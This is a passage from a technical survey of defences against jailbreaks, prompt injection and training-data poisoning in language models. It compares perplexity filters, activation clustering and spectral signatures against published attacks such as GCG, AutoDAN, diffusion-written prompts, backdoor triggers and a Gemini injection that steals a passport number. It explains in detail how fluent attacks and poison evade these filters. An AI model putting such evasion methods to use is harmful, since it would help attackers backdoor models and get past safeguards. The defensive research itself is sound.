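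The whole-prompt filter caught every attack on four of the models and let through 1% on the fifth, ChatGLM. The windowed filter caught them all. To measure false alarms, Jain and colleagues ran the same filters on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary instructions for testing assistants:

| Scoring model | AlpacaEval prompts passed, whole prompt | AlpacaEval prompts passed, windowed |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 88.94% | 85.22% |
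| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 97.27% | 96.15% |
| Guanaco-7B | 94.29% | 83.85% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 95.65% | 97.52% |
| MPT-7B-Chat | 92.42% | 92.92% |
| Average | 93.71% | 91.13% |

The averages correspond to false positive rates of 6.3% and 8.9%. The choice of scoring model mattered more than the choice between whole prompts and windows. With windows, Guanaco and ChatGLM both caught all the attacks, but Guanaco flagged about one clean instruction in six and ChatGLM one in forty.

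The five scoring models gave similar detection results, but they were tested on only one family of strings, suffixes that GCG had optimised on Vicuna and Guanaco. Nobody had tried to make these suffixes readable. When Jain and colleagues tested an attacker who also optimises for low perplexity, the prompts got past the filter more often.

The false positive rates probably result more from using AdvBench to set the threshold than from perplexity itself. AdvBench requests are short, correctly spelled English sentences that ask for one thing, such as a script that makes a self-driving car crash. Their wording is predictable even though they are harmful, so a threshold set at their highest perplexity is low. A clean prompt can exceed it just by containing a list of ingredients, a line of code or a sentence in Welsh. AlpacaEval prompts are fairly tidy, so the rates could be higher on real chats,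 which contain typing errors and pasted error messages.

Length also makes false alarms more likely with the windowed filter, which flags a prompt if any one window exceeds the threshold. An AdvBench request fills only one or two windows, whereas a long instruction fills many. This would help explain why the windowed filter produced more false alarms on average, though it produced slightly fewer with ChatGLM and MPT.

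A company could raise the threshold until the false alarms became tolerable. The filter would still catch the attacks only if they scored far enough above ordinary prompts, and a test with the threshold fixed at the AdvBench maximum cannot measure that gap.

### Adding length to the score

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) examined that gap with a much larger set of clean prompts, about 175,000 from seven sources. These included reading-comprehension questions, requests for code and nearly 7,000 prompts that people had sent to GPT-4. About two thirds of the prompts came from a single set of instructions. For the attacks, they used GCG to generate about 20 suffixes for each of 67 harmful requests, and added 79 jailbreaks written by people. They used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of every prompt.

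Nearly 90% of the machine-made attacks had a perplexity above 1,000. All of them scored above 200, excluding prompts that still had GCG's starting row of exclamation marks in place of a suffix, which Alon and Kamfonas did not count as attacks. Most clean prompts scored far lower, but some scored ten times higher than the attacks. These high-scoring clean prompts were often very short and tended to contain code, mathematics, misspellings, unusual symbols or words in other languages.

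Alon and Kamfonas gave a classifier two numbers for each prompt, its perplexity and its length in tokens. Length matters because a three-word message is too short to contain both a harmful request and a 20-token suffix. The classifier used boosted decision trees, a method that adds up many small yes-or-no rules. It could learn, for instance, that a perplexity of 2,000 is suspicious in a 50-token prompt but harmless in a 4-token one.

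They judged it by the F2 score, which combines precision $P$ with the true positive rate $R$ and gives more weight to the latter:

$$F_2 = \frac{5PR}{4P + R}.$$

On held-out prompts, the classifier scored 94.2%, while the best threshold on perplexity alone, about 1,000, scored 87.2%. The classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-generated attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by people, which have perplexities similar to those of ordinary prompts.

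The classifier caught 355 attacks and missed 27, so its published F2 of 94.2% is possible only if it flagged just one or two of the about 26,000 clean prompts in the test set. That false-alarm rate is far lower than the 6% to 9% of Jain and colleagues, with the same kind of attack, which suggests that calibration on plain harmful requests caused many of their false alarms.

The estimate is still optimistic for a real training pool, because the clean test prompts came from the same seven sources as the clean training prompts. A pool of new chats would contain prompts unlike any the classifier was trained on.

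The attacks were even more uniform. All of them came from GCG with its default settings, and each was a one-sentence request with a suffix that started as 20 exclamation marks. Their lengths therefore fell in a narrow range, and the classifier partly learned the typical length of this generator's output. A longer request would put an attack outside that range without making the gibberish any more natural. It would also lower the perplexity, because Alon and Kamfonas scored whole prompts rather than windows. They also made about 20 suffixes for each request, so versions of the same request may have ended up in both the training and test sets, which would make the test easier.

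Taking prompt length into account should still help somewhat against other attacks, because very short prompts cause many of the false alarms and have little room for an optimised suffix. A filter could exempt them or give them a higher threshold without using any information about GCG.

### Google's tests on Gemini

Shi and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested perplexity filters against indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read for a user, such as an email or a calendar invitation. The tests used Gemini, and the hidden instructions were to send the user's passport number to the attacker. The filter scored only the text that Gemini had retrieved. As in the jailbreak tests, the attack targets a model that has already been trained.

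Three automated methods wrote the hidden text. Beam Search adds a suffix of random-looking tokens, while Actor Critic and TAP produce readable English. Shi and colleagues first tested Gemini 1.5, with the threshold set to flag 1% of clean emails. They later tested Gemini 2.0, again with a 1% false positive rate, and measured how often each method's best text still stole the passport number:

| Method | Text | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Caught, Gemini 1.5 Pro | Best attack on Gemini 2.0, no filter | Best attack on Gemini 2.0, with filter |
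|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Search | Gibberish suffix | 75% | 68.75% | 98.6% | 97.8% |
| Actor Critic | Readable | 0% | 0% | 96.8% | 65.4% |
| TAP | Readable | 0% | 0% | 100% | 99.8% |

In the tests on Gemini 1.5, the filter caught most of the gibberish attacks and none of the readable ones, as expected from a measure of unnatural text. Applying it to windows of 20 tokens raised detection of the gibberish to 90.5% at the same false positive rate. The clean emails were all spam, so the false positive rate may be higher or lower on a normal inbox.

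The filter barely affected even the gibberish attack on Gemini 2.0. The two sets of results measure different things. The detection rate is the share of all attack texts that the filter catches, but an attacker needs only one text that works and gets through. If a filter has an independent 75% chance of catching each text, its chance of catching all 16 is $0.75^{16}$, or about 1%. Actor Critic's fall from 96.8% to 65.4% probably means that the filter stopped its strongest text and a weaker one took its place.

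Poisoning a training pool is harder in one respect, because one example is rarely enough. An attacker who knew which string passes the filter could build many prompts around it, but a chat service doesn't directly show what its training filter removed. An attacker who guesses the scoring model and threshold can test prompts on their own computer, but this is less reliable than testing them on the real filter.

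Shi and colleagues also ran the three methods with the filter in place during the search. The best texts then succeeded in 62% to 75% of tests, a lower rate than before for Beam Search and TAP. The researchers suspect that a defence can produce such results by giving the search poorer feedback, without making the model safer. An attacker would use the texts from the first search, so the higher figures are the better guide to the risk.

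### Tests on training data

Poisoned training data can also be gibberish, like the optimised text of Bouaziz and colleagues, and the jailbreak results suggest that a windowed filter would catch much of it. But several researchers have tested perplexity filters on readable poisoned examples, and the filters failed every time. In most cases the poisoned text was less surprising than the clean data.

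Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor-Powered Prompt Injection Attacks Nullify Defense Methods*, poisoned 2% of 100,000 fine-tuning examples to plant a backdoor. The backdoor makes a model ignore the user's request and obey any instruction that sits between two copies of a trigger phrase. Each poisoned prompt contained the user's instruction, then a second instruction between two copies of the trigger, then the user's instruction again.

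The repetition helps hide the trigger, because a language model can easily predict the second copy of a sentence. If every token in a second "Why is my soup salty?" had a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the pair would be about 5, compared with 21 for the question alone. When Chen, Li and colleagues ranked prompts with three scoring models, the poisoned prompts had a lower average perplexity than the clean ones. A filter that removed the highest-scoring prompts would mostly have removed clean data.

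They also tried the idea behind ONION, comparing the perplexity of each poisoned prompt with that of the same prompt without its trigger. The trigger was a greeting in square brackets, and removing it hardly changed the perplexity. A windowed score, which they did not test, would stop the repeated sentence from lowering the average, but it would help only if the trigger itself was surprising.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed figures. The attacker publishes a dataset that plants a backdoor but also improves a model's score on a popular benchmark, which gives developers a reason to train on it. The researchers used three kinds of data. In MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the trigger was a change in how the answer options were labelled. In a set of tweets, it was any mention of AI, and the model learned to classify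 those tweets as negative. In FalseReject, a set of harmless questions that models tend to refuse, it was a question about preventing self-harm or reducing the harm from drugs, which the model learned to refuse. The backdoors worked in 82% to 100% of tests in the main experiments, which used supervised fine-tuning, and in at most 30% with DPO.

Wu and colleagues scored the poisoned prompts and an equal number of clean ones with GPT-2:

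| Dataset | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 2.8% |
| Tweets | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0% |
| FalseReject | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0% |

The true positive rates are measured at a false positive rate of up to 5%, and flagging 5% of the prompts at random would have caught more of the poisoned ones. AUROC is the probability that a random poisoned prompt scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUROC of 0.084 means the filter rates the clean prompt as more suspicious about 92% of the time.

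The clean tweets also show why a threshold set for one kind of data can't be used on another. Their median perplexity is more than nine times that of the clean exam questions, so a threshold that suited the exam questions would reject most of the tweets.

Wu and colleagues also planted backdoors with rare tokens and invisible characters, which a perplexity filter seems more likely to flag, but they gave no perplexity results for those. The failure in the table therefore applies only to triggers made from a topic or a format. An ordinary user could also put such a trigger in a prompt, but the attacker in this experiment chose the answers too, which a chatbot user can't do.

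A filter can also score the response, since that is the part the model learns to write. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025) used the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 to score fine-tuning data in which a malicious supplier had planted biased responses. The biased responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the clean ones. A language model had helped write the biased responses, and model-written text tends to have low perplexity. In preference tuning on chats, a model writes every response, so a perplexity test is even less able to separate poisoned responses from clean ones.

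*Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the written reasoning that a model learns to produce before its answer. It tested a perplexity filter on 100 poisoned examples about organic chemistry and 100 clean ones on subjects such as physics, mathematics and crosswords. A threshold low enough to catch 15% of the poisoned examples also removed 18% of the clean ones. The filter did no better than chance, even though the difference in subject gave it an extra clue.

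Poison often scores low, and Wu and colleagues suggest that flagging text with unusually low perplexity instead may help. On their data, reversing the filter would turn the AUROC of 0.084 into 0.916 and that of 0.098 into 0.902, but the exam questions would reach only 0.586. There is also no general reason for this approach to work. The prompts of Chen, Li and colleagues scored low because they repeated a sentence, while in the tweets and FalseReject the trigger was a subject that may have been easier for GPT-2 to predict. Clean prompts score low for similar reasons, for example when a user pastes in a standard contract or sends the same question twice.

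## Optimised prompts that read like ordinary text

GCG produces gibberish because its search selects only for the effect on the model. An adaptive attacker, who knows that a company filters for perplexity, needs text that has both the intended effect and low perplexity. These aims conflict whenever the most effective token is one that a writer would rarely use in that place. Whether a perplexity filter can last as a defence depends on how much of the effect attackers must give up to pass it, and in 2023 they appeared to have to give up most of it.

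### Adding perplexity to the search

Jain and colleagues gave GCG both aims at once by changing the loss that it minimises to

$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{ppl}}.$$

$L_{\text{target}}$ is low when the model is likely to start the response the attacker wants, and $L_{\text{ppl}}$ is low when the suffix is easy to predict. A larger $\alpha$ gives more weight to $L_{\text{ppl}}$ and less to $L_{\text{target}}$. Suppose a token replacement lowers $L_{\text{target}}$ by 0.05 but raises $L_{\text{ppl}}$ by 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.1$ the total changes by $-0.045 + 0.03 = -0.015$, so the search accepts the replacement. With $\alpha = 0.2$ it changes by $-0.04 + 0.06 = 0.02$, so the search rejects it.

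The search could not achieve both aims well. At a weight of 0.1, nearly all the 20-token suffixes passed the filter on whole prompts, but only 20% passed the windowed filter. Even at that weight, the suffixes worked only about as well as no suffix, and at higher weights they did worse than the bare request.

A shorter suffix did better. Jain and colleagues compared three lengths at the same weight:

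| Suffix length | Attack success rate | Passed the windowed filter |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 32% | 17% |
| 10 tokens | 52% | 32% |
| 5 tokens | 34% | 27% |

These figures don't show how many suffixes both worked and passed. If working and passing were independent, about 17% of 10-token suffixes and 5% of 20-token suffixes would do both. The real shares may be lower, since the most readable suffixes are probably the least effective.

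Jain and colleagues attributed the result to the weakness of existing methods for optimising text, and left open whether better ones would appear. Their result therefore reflects the limits of GCG as much as the strength of the filter.

### Writing the suffix from left to right

GCG edits a string of fixed length one token at a time. Changing the second word can make every later word unnatural, so the search repeatedly loses progress towards readable text. *AutoDAN* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by adding one token at a time from left to right, as a language model does when it generates text.

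AutoDAN picks each token in two steps. It first makes a shortlist, using gradients to estimate each token's effect on the model and adding a term for how natural the token is. Without that term, the shortlist contains almost no readable tokens. It then computes the exact score of each shortlisted token $v$:

$$s(v) = w \log p(y^{*} \mid x, v) + \log p(v \mid x),$$

where $x$ is the prompt so far, $y^{*}$ is the desired response and $w$ is a weight.

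AutoDAN picks words to serve the attack mainly where many words would sound natural. After "Once upon a", only "time" is likely, so the second term of the sum dominates and the search picks "time". After "We walked to the", hundreds of words are about equally natural, so the first term can determine the choice, and the search picks the word that best serves the attack.

Zhu and colleagues tested this on jailbreak prompts. They set a perplexity threshold of 884, which flagged 10% of more than 20,000 real user prompts, and attacked the open model Vicuna-7B with requests that the search had not trained on:

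| Method | Average perplexity of suffix | Success without filter | Success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 287,884 | 96.4% | 0% |
| GCG with a perplexity term | 1,143 | 86.9% | 21.1% |
| AutoDAN | 12 | 88.0% | 88.0% |

The real user prompts had a median perplexity of 126, about ten times that of AutoDAN's suffixes. A perplexity filter would have to flag over 90% of them to push AutoDAN's success rate below 60%. The evaluation had two problems, but neither is large enough to make the filter effective. Zhu and colleagues scored each suffix as a continuation of the request before it, which makes its first tokens easier to predict and may explain part of the difference in perplexity. They also counted any response without a standard refusal phrase as a success, which overstated success on Vicuna by about ten points.

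The attacker did not need to know which model the filter used for scoring. The filter used Vicuna-13B, but suffixes that AutoDAN wrote with Guanaco, a relative of Vicuna, and with Pythia, an unrelated model, also passed it with no loss of success.

The same experiments weaken the 2023 result for GCG itself. On Guanaco, GCG with a perplexity term still succeeded 69.6% of the time after filtering, compared with 28% for the bare requests. However, this filter scored the whole suffix rather than short windows, so it was easier to pass than the one Jain and colleagues based their conclusion on.

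### Staying just under the threshold

The combined loss also makes the attacker's task harder than necessary, because it penalises surprising tokens even in a prompt that would already pass the filter, which only compares a score with a threshold. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) optimised only for the attack's effect and excluded any token replacement that would make the prompt fail the filter.

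One filter estimated perplexity from how often each pair of neighbouring tokens occurs in a trillion tokens of text. It scored windows of eight tokens, with a threshold that about 99.9% of clean prompts passed. Unmodified attacks mostly failed to pass the filter. When GCG was adapted to the filter, its average success rate over ten models was 24%, compared with 28% without the filter. A stronger attack, which places a suffix found by random search inside a fixed template, fell from 89% without the filter to 82% when adapted to it.

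This filter was lenient, allowing only one false alarm in a thousand, and text made of common word pairs can still be improbable under a language model that uses the whole sentence. The result shows that a filter with very few false alarms weakens attacks only a little, but a stricter one could weaken them more. On Llama-2-7B, even this filter cut the stronger attack's success rate from 82% to 63%.

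### Attacks written by diffusion models

More recent attacks generate prompts with a model that already writes fluently. A diffusion language model starts with noise or blanks and fills in the whole text over several rounds, so it doesn't have to work from left to right. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) uses this ability to work backwards. It starts with a chosen response and has the diffusion model fill in a prompt that would plausibly come before it.

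The method needs no access to the target model. It was tested with 2,000 sampled prompts for each of 100 harmful requests. At least one prompt worked for every request on three ordinary open models, and for 88% of requests on the most resistant of three hardened models. GCG, which optimised prompts against each model, had success rates of 70% to 97% on the ordinary models and 1% to 20% on the hardened ones. The diffusion model's prompts had similar perplexities to harmless prompts from two public datasets, though this comparison does not give a detection rate.

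*Diffusion Language Models for Perplexity-Aware Black-Box Attacks* (Al-Lawati, Eshra and colleagues, 2026) tests an attack that looks for prompts that make a model produce extremely long output, at least 20,000 tokens, rather than harmful content. Earlier versions of this attack searched over lists of numbers and converted each list to tokens through a random mapping, which produced strings of rare characters from several scripts. The new version replaces the random mapping with a diffusion model and keeps the same search.

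One filter was calibrated on 735 real user prompts from OASST1, a public set of conversations. It divided each prompt's log-probability by the number of characters instead of tokens. Rare characters often split into several tokens, most of them easy to predict, so dividing by tokens makes gibberish look more natural than it is.

| Prompts | Median perplexity per character | Flagged at a 1% false positive rate | Flagged at a 5% false positive rate |
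|---|---|---|---|
| Real user prompts | 1.9 | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| Successful prompts, random mapping | 38,000 | 100% | 100% |
| Successful prompts, diffusion model | 3.6 | 67.9% | 94.2% |

About a third of the diffusion model's successful prompts passed at the 1% setting, although the search did not select for passing. An attacker who also discarded the least natural candidates would do better. Still, this is the best result so far for a perplexity filter against fluent attacks, and few prompts passed at the 5% setting. The diffusion model was small, with 2.3 billion parameters, and its prompts contained invented product names and unfinished sentences, which a more capable model would produce less often.

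The threshold is also uncertain, because only seven or eight unusual messages, one per cent of the 735 prompts, determined it. The detection rate depends heavily on the threshold, as the jump from 67.9% to 94.2% shows.

### Jailbreaks that need no search

People can write fluent attacks by hand, and many have published theirs. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested six defences on 100 jailbreak prompts, mostly from public forums, code repositories and datasets. The prompts used techniques such as role-play and invented scenarios, and nobody had optimised them against any defence.

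The perplexity detector, which scored windows of ten tokens, flagged none of the 3,000 records, although the jailbreak succeeded in 346 of them. A separate rule based on token ratios filtered 803 other records.

The figure of 3,000 overstates the amount of evidence, because Pratap and colleagues counted each of the 100 prompts once for every combination of six models and five thresholds, and a prompt that isn't flagged at a detector's lowest threshold can't be flagged at a higher one. They also did not measure how many ordinary prompts each threshold would flag, so the audit can't show whether a stricter setting would have caught some of the attacks without flagging too many ordinary prompts. It does confirm, on current models, what Alon and Kamfonas found in 2023 about human-written jailbreaks.

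### Traces that a finer test can find

A fluent suffix can still differ from the request in front of it. In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) looked for the point where a prompt's entropy changes. They collected 1,012 jailbreak prompts from five automated attacks, including AutoDAN, and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with a similar spread of perplexities so that whole-prompt perplexity couldn't separate the two sets. Its AUROC was between 0.46 and 0.51 on six models, no better than guessing.

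Windowed perplexity reached 0.77 to 0.91 on the same prompts. Alshaalan and Rodrigues then tried a running total based on entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token before it reads that token. They standardised each token's entropy against the chatbot's own system prompt, giving a value $Z_t$, and updated the total by

$$W_t = \max(0,\; W_{t-1} + Z_t).$$

In ordinary text $Z_t$ is sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so the total keeps falling back to zero. A suffix that holds the uncertainty slightly above normal for 15 tokens raises the total steadily, even if no single token stands out. This test had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.91. It beat the best windowed filter on four models, tied on one and lost on one.

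The running total mattered more than the use of entropy. When Alshaalan and Rodrigues kept a running total of ordinary surprisal on Llama-2-7B, the AUROC was 0.92, compared with 0.88 for entropy. A company that already computes perplexity could therefore try this test with almost no extra computation.

These results show that fluent suffixes often leave traces, but they don't show that a filter can use those traces reliably. A fifth of the attacks came from GCG, which produces gibberish that a windowed score finds easily. On Llama-2-7B, the reported figures imply that the entropy test flagged roughly a fifth of the harmless prompts at its best setting, though the researchers' selection method made these prompts harder than average. None of the attacks tried to evade the entropy test. The test also looks for a change partway through a prompt, and a prompt that a diffusion model wrote from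 start to finish may not contain one. Honest users also produce such changes when they paste an error log after a question.

### Fluent poison in training data

Anyone who plants examples in training data can just as easily use a language model to make them fluent. *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* studied an attack in which a contractor supplies poisoned prompts and responses for supervised fine-tuning. One aim was to insert advertisements for an invented company, Gibble, into summaries of product reviews.

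One language model wrote the biased responses and a second scored how biased they seemed. The first then revised them to lower that score, and the loop repeated. The resulting responses had an average perplexity of 7.8, against 14.1 for clean ones, even though the loop did not select for low perplexity. Training on 10,000 examples that included 25 of these responses made a model advertise Gibble in 69.4% of its review summaries. A smaller model trained on that model's output advertised it in 76.9%.

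The comparison favours the attacker in two ways. Gemma 2 27B wrote the biased responses and also measured their perplexity, and models tend to assign low perplexity to their own writing. The clean responses also came from a mixture of tasks, some of which may have less predictable answers than review summaries. Another scoring model, or a comparison limited to summaries, might show a smaller gap. But a filter for high perplexity would be useful only if the biased responses had higher perplexity than the clean ones, and nothing in the averages suggests that they would.

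The same attack can look suspicious in one collection of text and unusually normal in another, because clean data varies so much. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured this on poisoned documents that a model looks up when answering, not on training data. A perplexity filter had an AUROC of 0.548 and 0.760 on two collections of general-knowledge text. On financial text it was 0.197, because the poisoned documents had an average perplexity of 11.4 and the clean ones 20.1. The paper argues against flagging low-perplexity text instead, since that would penalise the most reliable legitimate passages. A training pool mixes many kinds of text, so it would contain all of these cases.

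### Whether a filter raises the attacker's costs

Defenders can reply that a filter can be worth running even if some attacks get past it. Jain and colleagues proposed judging attackers by their computing budget. They pointed out that GCG already takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as comparable attacks on image classifiers, so a defence that multiplies the computation again could put the attack out of reach. A filter also removes attacks that people copy unchanged.

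The evidence supports the second part of this argument well. Zhu and colleagues' filter reduced the success rate of plain GCG from 96.4% to zero, and Al-Lawati and colleagues' filter flagged every prompt from the random mapping. Many people who try a published jailbreak string on a chatbot will not adapt it, so a filter should keep most such strings out of a training pool.

The argument that filtering makes attacks harder is strongest where the attacker needs a difficult search and has no fluent substitute. Gradient matching, which Bouaziz and colleagues used to plant a secret response, is a likely example. The search must already match a precise direction in the model's weights, and requiring readable text would leave far fewer strings to choose from. The prompt-only attack of Chen, Guo and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much less effective an attack might become. With the trigger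 present, their optimised prefixes made responses nearly twice as toxic as sentences selected from existing text did. A filter that removed the odd prefixes would have left the attacker with the weaker method, although the researchers did not test one.

Making jailbreak prompts fluent now takes little extra computation. Zhu and colleagues ran AutoDAN for the same 500 steps as GCG, and it usually reached full strength within about 200. The diffusion model of Al-Lawati and colleagues accounted for 3% to 11% of the computation in one of their two attacks. In *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM*, the fluent attack used orders of magnitude less computation than its competitors, including GCG. Boreiko and colleagues had warned that a filter could seem secure merely because testing candidates against it took so much computation, a protection that disappears once someone finds a more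 efficient search.

A filter still makes the attacker generate more candidates for the same number to pass. At the detection rates Al-Lawati and colleagues measured, the attacker needs about 3 times as many at a 1% false positive rate and 17 times as many at 5%. Needing 17 times as many would be a serious obstacle if each candidate took hours of GCG, but it matters little when a small model can write thousands of prompts with little compute. The attacker can also score candidates on their own approximation of the filter and submit only those that pass, which keeps the number of submissions low. AutoDAN's success against a filter with an unfamiliar scoring model suggests that such an approximation can be good enough.

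Some attackers don't need to search for an optimised prompt. The contractor in the Gibble study could ask an ordinary language model for the poisoned text, and the coin-flip prompts of Hillel and colleagues are plain requests that a user can type by hand. A perplexity filter makes these attacks almost no harder.

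## Outlier detection in embeddings, training loss and gradients

Poisoned prompts in ordinary English pass a perplexity filter but may differ from the rest of the pool in other ways. Outlier detection describes each example by numbers, such as its embedding, training loss or gradient, and flags examples whose numbers are unusual.

### A pool of ten prompts

An embedding is a list of numbers that gives a text a position in space, with similar texts close together. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the common detectors work. In this invented example, the horizontal position runs from cooking questions on the left to programming questions on the right, and the vertical position shows how strongly a prompt asks the model to choose at random. The pool has eight clean prompts and two poisoned ones. Both poisoned prompts ask the model to flip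 a coin, like those of Hillel and colleagues.

| Prompts | Positions | Distance to nearest neighbour | Mahalanobis distance, whole pool | Mahalanobis distance, clean statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisoned | (−1, 4), (1, 4) | 2.0 | 1.82 | 4.63 |
| Two clean, at the ends | (−6, 0), (6, 0) | 2.2 | 1.83 | 1.60 |
| Six other clean | (−4, 1), (−2, −1), (0, 1), (0, −1), (2, −1), (4, 1) | 2.0 to 2.2 | 0.11 to 1.19 | 1.15 to 1.57 |

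The simplest score is the distance to the nearest other prompt. If the attacker had sent only the prompt at (1, 4), its nearest neighbour would be 3.2 away, the largest distance in the pool. With two poisoned prompts, each is the other's nearest neighbour, and the clean prompts at the ends score higher. A detector can instead use the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour. This helps only if $k$ is at least the size of the poisoned group, and a larger $k$ also raises the scores of rare clean topics. With $k = 2$, the poisoned prompts score 3.2 and the clean ones at the ends score 4.1.

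Mahalanobis distance measures how far an example lies from the centre, in units of the pool's own spread:

$$d(x) = \sqrt{(x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ is the mean position and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much the data varies in each direction. The clean prompts vary a lot from left to right and very little vertically, so being 4 units up is far more unusual than being 6 units to the side. With the mean and covariance of the clean prompts, the poisoned ones score 4.63 and no clean one exceeds 1.60.

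A company filtering its pool doesn't know which prompts are clean, so it has to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ from all ten. The two poisoned prompts then shift the centre towards themselves and widen the vertical spread, which lowers their score to 1.82, just below that of the clean prompts at the ends. Mahalanobis distance therefore works only if the company has a trusted clean sample or the poisoned group is too small to distort the estimates.

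An isolation forest cuts the data at random and counts how many cuts it takes to isolate each training example. Each cut picks a dimension and then a position between the lowest and highest values. In the worked example, the first cut has a 30% chance of separating the poisoned pair from the rest, because there is a wide gap below them, and one more cut then splits the pair. The first cut has only an 8% chance of isolating the clean prompt at (6, 0). The method works best when the poisoned examples are few and have empty space around them, since a large group takes many cuts to break up. Building each tree on a small random sample, commonly 256 examples, reduces this problem. If 1% of the pool is poisoned, such a sample contains only two or three poisoned examples.

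### Clustering a model's activations

Outlier detection can also use numbers from the model that trains on the data. Each layer of a network turns an example into a list of numbers called activations. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, found that clean and poisoned images overlapped in their raw pixels but separated in the activations of a network trained on them. A trigger reliably predicts the label the attacker chose, so training strengthens the network's response to it. This method requires training a model on the unfiltered data, removing suspicious examples and training again from the start.

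*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) introduced activation clustering, which divides the activations for each label into two groups. In their one test on text, they added the signature "travelerthehorse" to positive film reviews and labelled them negative. After training a classifier, they reduced the last layer's activations for each review labelled negative to ten numbers and ran k-means, which finds two centres and assigns each example to the nearer one. The two clusters, of 4,798 and 479 reviews, perfectly separated the clean reviews from the poisoned ones.

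The wrong labels probably made this easy. The classifier had learned to tell positive reviews from negative ones, so a positive review labelled negative still produced activations typical of positive reviews. Correctly labelled poison would not have this mismatch between label and activations.

K-means also produces two clusters when there is no poison, so the defender needs a rule for deciding whether either is suspicious. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues found that clean categories split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, so a much smaller cluster suggests poison. They also tried the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. *Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the silhouette score missed more than half of the image attacks tested, which used subtler triggers. The most reliable rule was to train a new model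 without the suspected cluster and see whether it gave those examples a different label.

All of this works only if the difference between clean and poisoned examples is the largest division in the data. K-means would instead split the ten-prompt pool into a cooking side and a programming side, because the clean prompts differ more from each other horizontally than the poisoned ones differ from them vertically. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues tested categories with several natural subgroups, such as the digits 7, 8 and 9 under one label, and still found nearly all the poison. But they typically poisoned 15% to 30% of a category, a far larger share than an attacker could expect to reach in a pool of millions of chats.

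### Spectral signatures

Tran and colleagues' method gives each example a continuous score instead of forcing a split. For examples $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with the same label, let $R(x_i)$ be the activations and $\hat R$ their average. The method subtracts $\hat R$ from every row, stacks the results in a matrix and finds its top right singular vector $v$, the direction in which the centred data varies most. The score is the squared projection on that direction:

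$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i)-\hat R)\cdot v\big)^2.$$

The defender sets an upper limit on the share of poison, removes 1.5 times that share of examples from the top of the ranking, and retrains. With a limit of 5%, the filter removes 7.5% of every category, including those without poison.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small images with 5,000 per category, 250 poisoned images made a network misclassify more than 90% of test images containing the trigger. After filtering and retraining, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data.

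The method relies on the poison creating a lot of variation, which takes either many poisoned examples or a large distance from the clean ones. Tran and colleagues prove that the two groups are separable if

$$\|\mu_D-\mu_W\|^2 \ge \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\mu_D$ and $\mu_W$ are the clean and poisoned means, $\sigma^2$ is a bound on the variance within each group in any direction, and $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share. The distance that guarantees success grows quickly as the share falls:

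| Poisoned share | Distance between the means that guarantees separation |
|---|---|
| 5% | 11σ |
| 1% | 24σ |
| 0.1% | 77σ |
| 0.025%, or 250 examples in a million | 155σ |

The method can work at shorter distances, but the trend is a problem for chat data. Souly and colleagues found that an attack's success depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, so an attacker's 250 examples can stay effective while the growing pool weakens their spectral signature.

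In the ten-prompt pool, the top direction is horizontal. The poisoned prompts score 1 and the clean ones at the ends score 36, so the filter would remove clean prompts. If the poisoned prompts were at a height of 12 instead of 4, the top direction would be vertical, and the poisoned prompts would score 92, while no clean prompt would score above 12.

An attacker can also make poisoned examples hard to separate from clean ones. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) used poisoned images that looked like the category they were labelled as. The researchers ran the spectral signatures filter on sets of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, and specified which category to examine. The filter flagged 135 images per set. In most sets none of these were poisoned, and in the best case they included about half of the poisoned images.

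Results on code models are more mixed. Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested spectral signatures on models that summarise code. The attacks renamed variables or inserted code that has no effect when the program runs. Without a defence, every attack succeeded 100% of the time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The method's usual settings, carried over from earlier work, were not the best ones in two thirds of the scenarios. In one scenario with 5% poison, they left the attack success rate at 100%, while better settings cut it to 4.29%.

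A defender would struggle to find those better settings, because they differed from attack to attack and measuring the attack success rate requires the trigger. Le and colleagues also found that the true positive rate, which earlier studies had used to choose settings, was only weakly related to whether the backdoor survived. The filter removed 10% or 15% of the data in every test, so at a 1% poisoning rate at least 90% of the removed examples were clean.

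### SPECTRE

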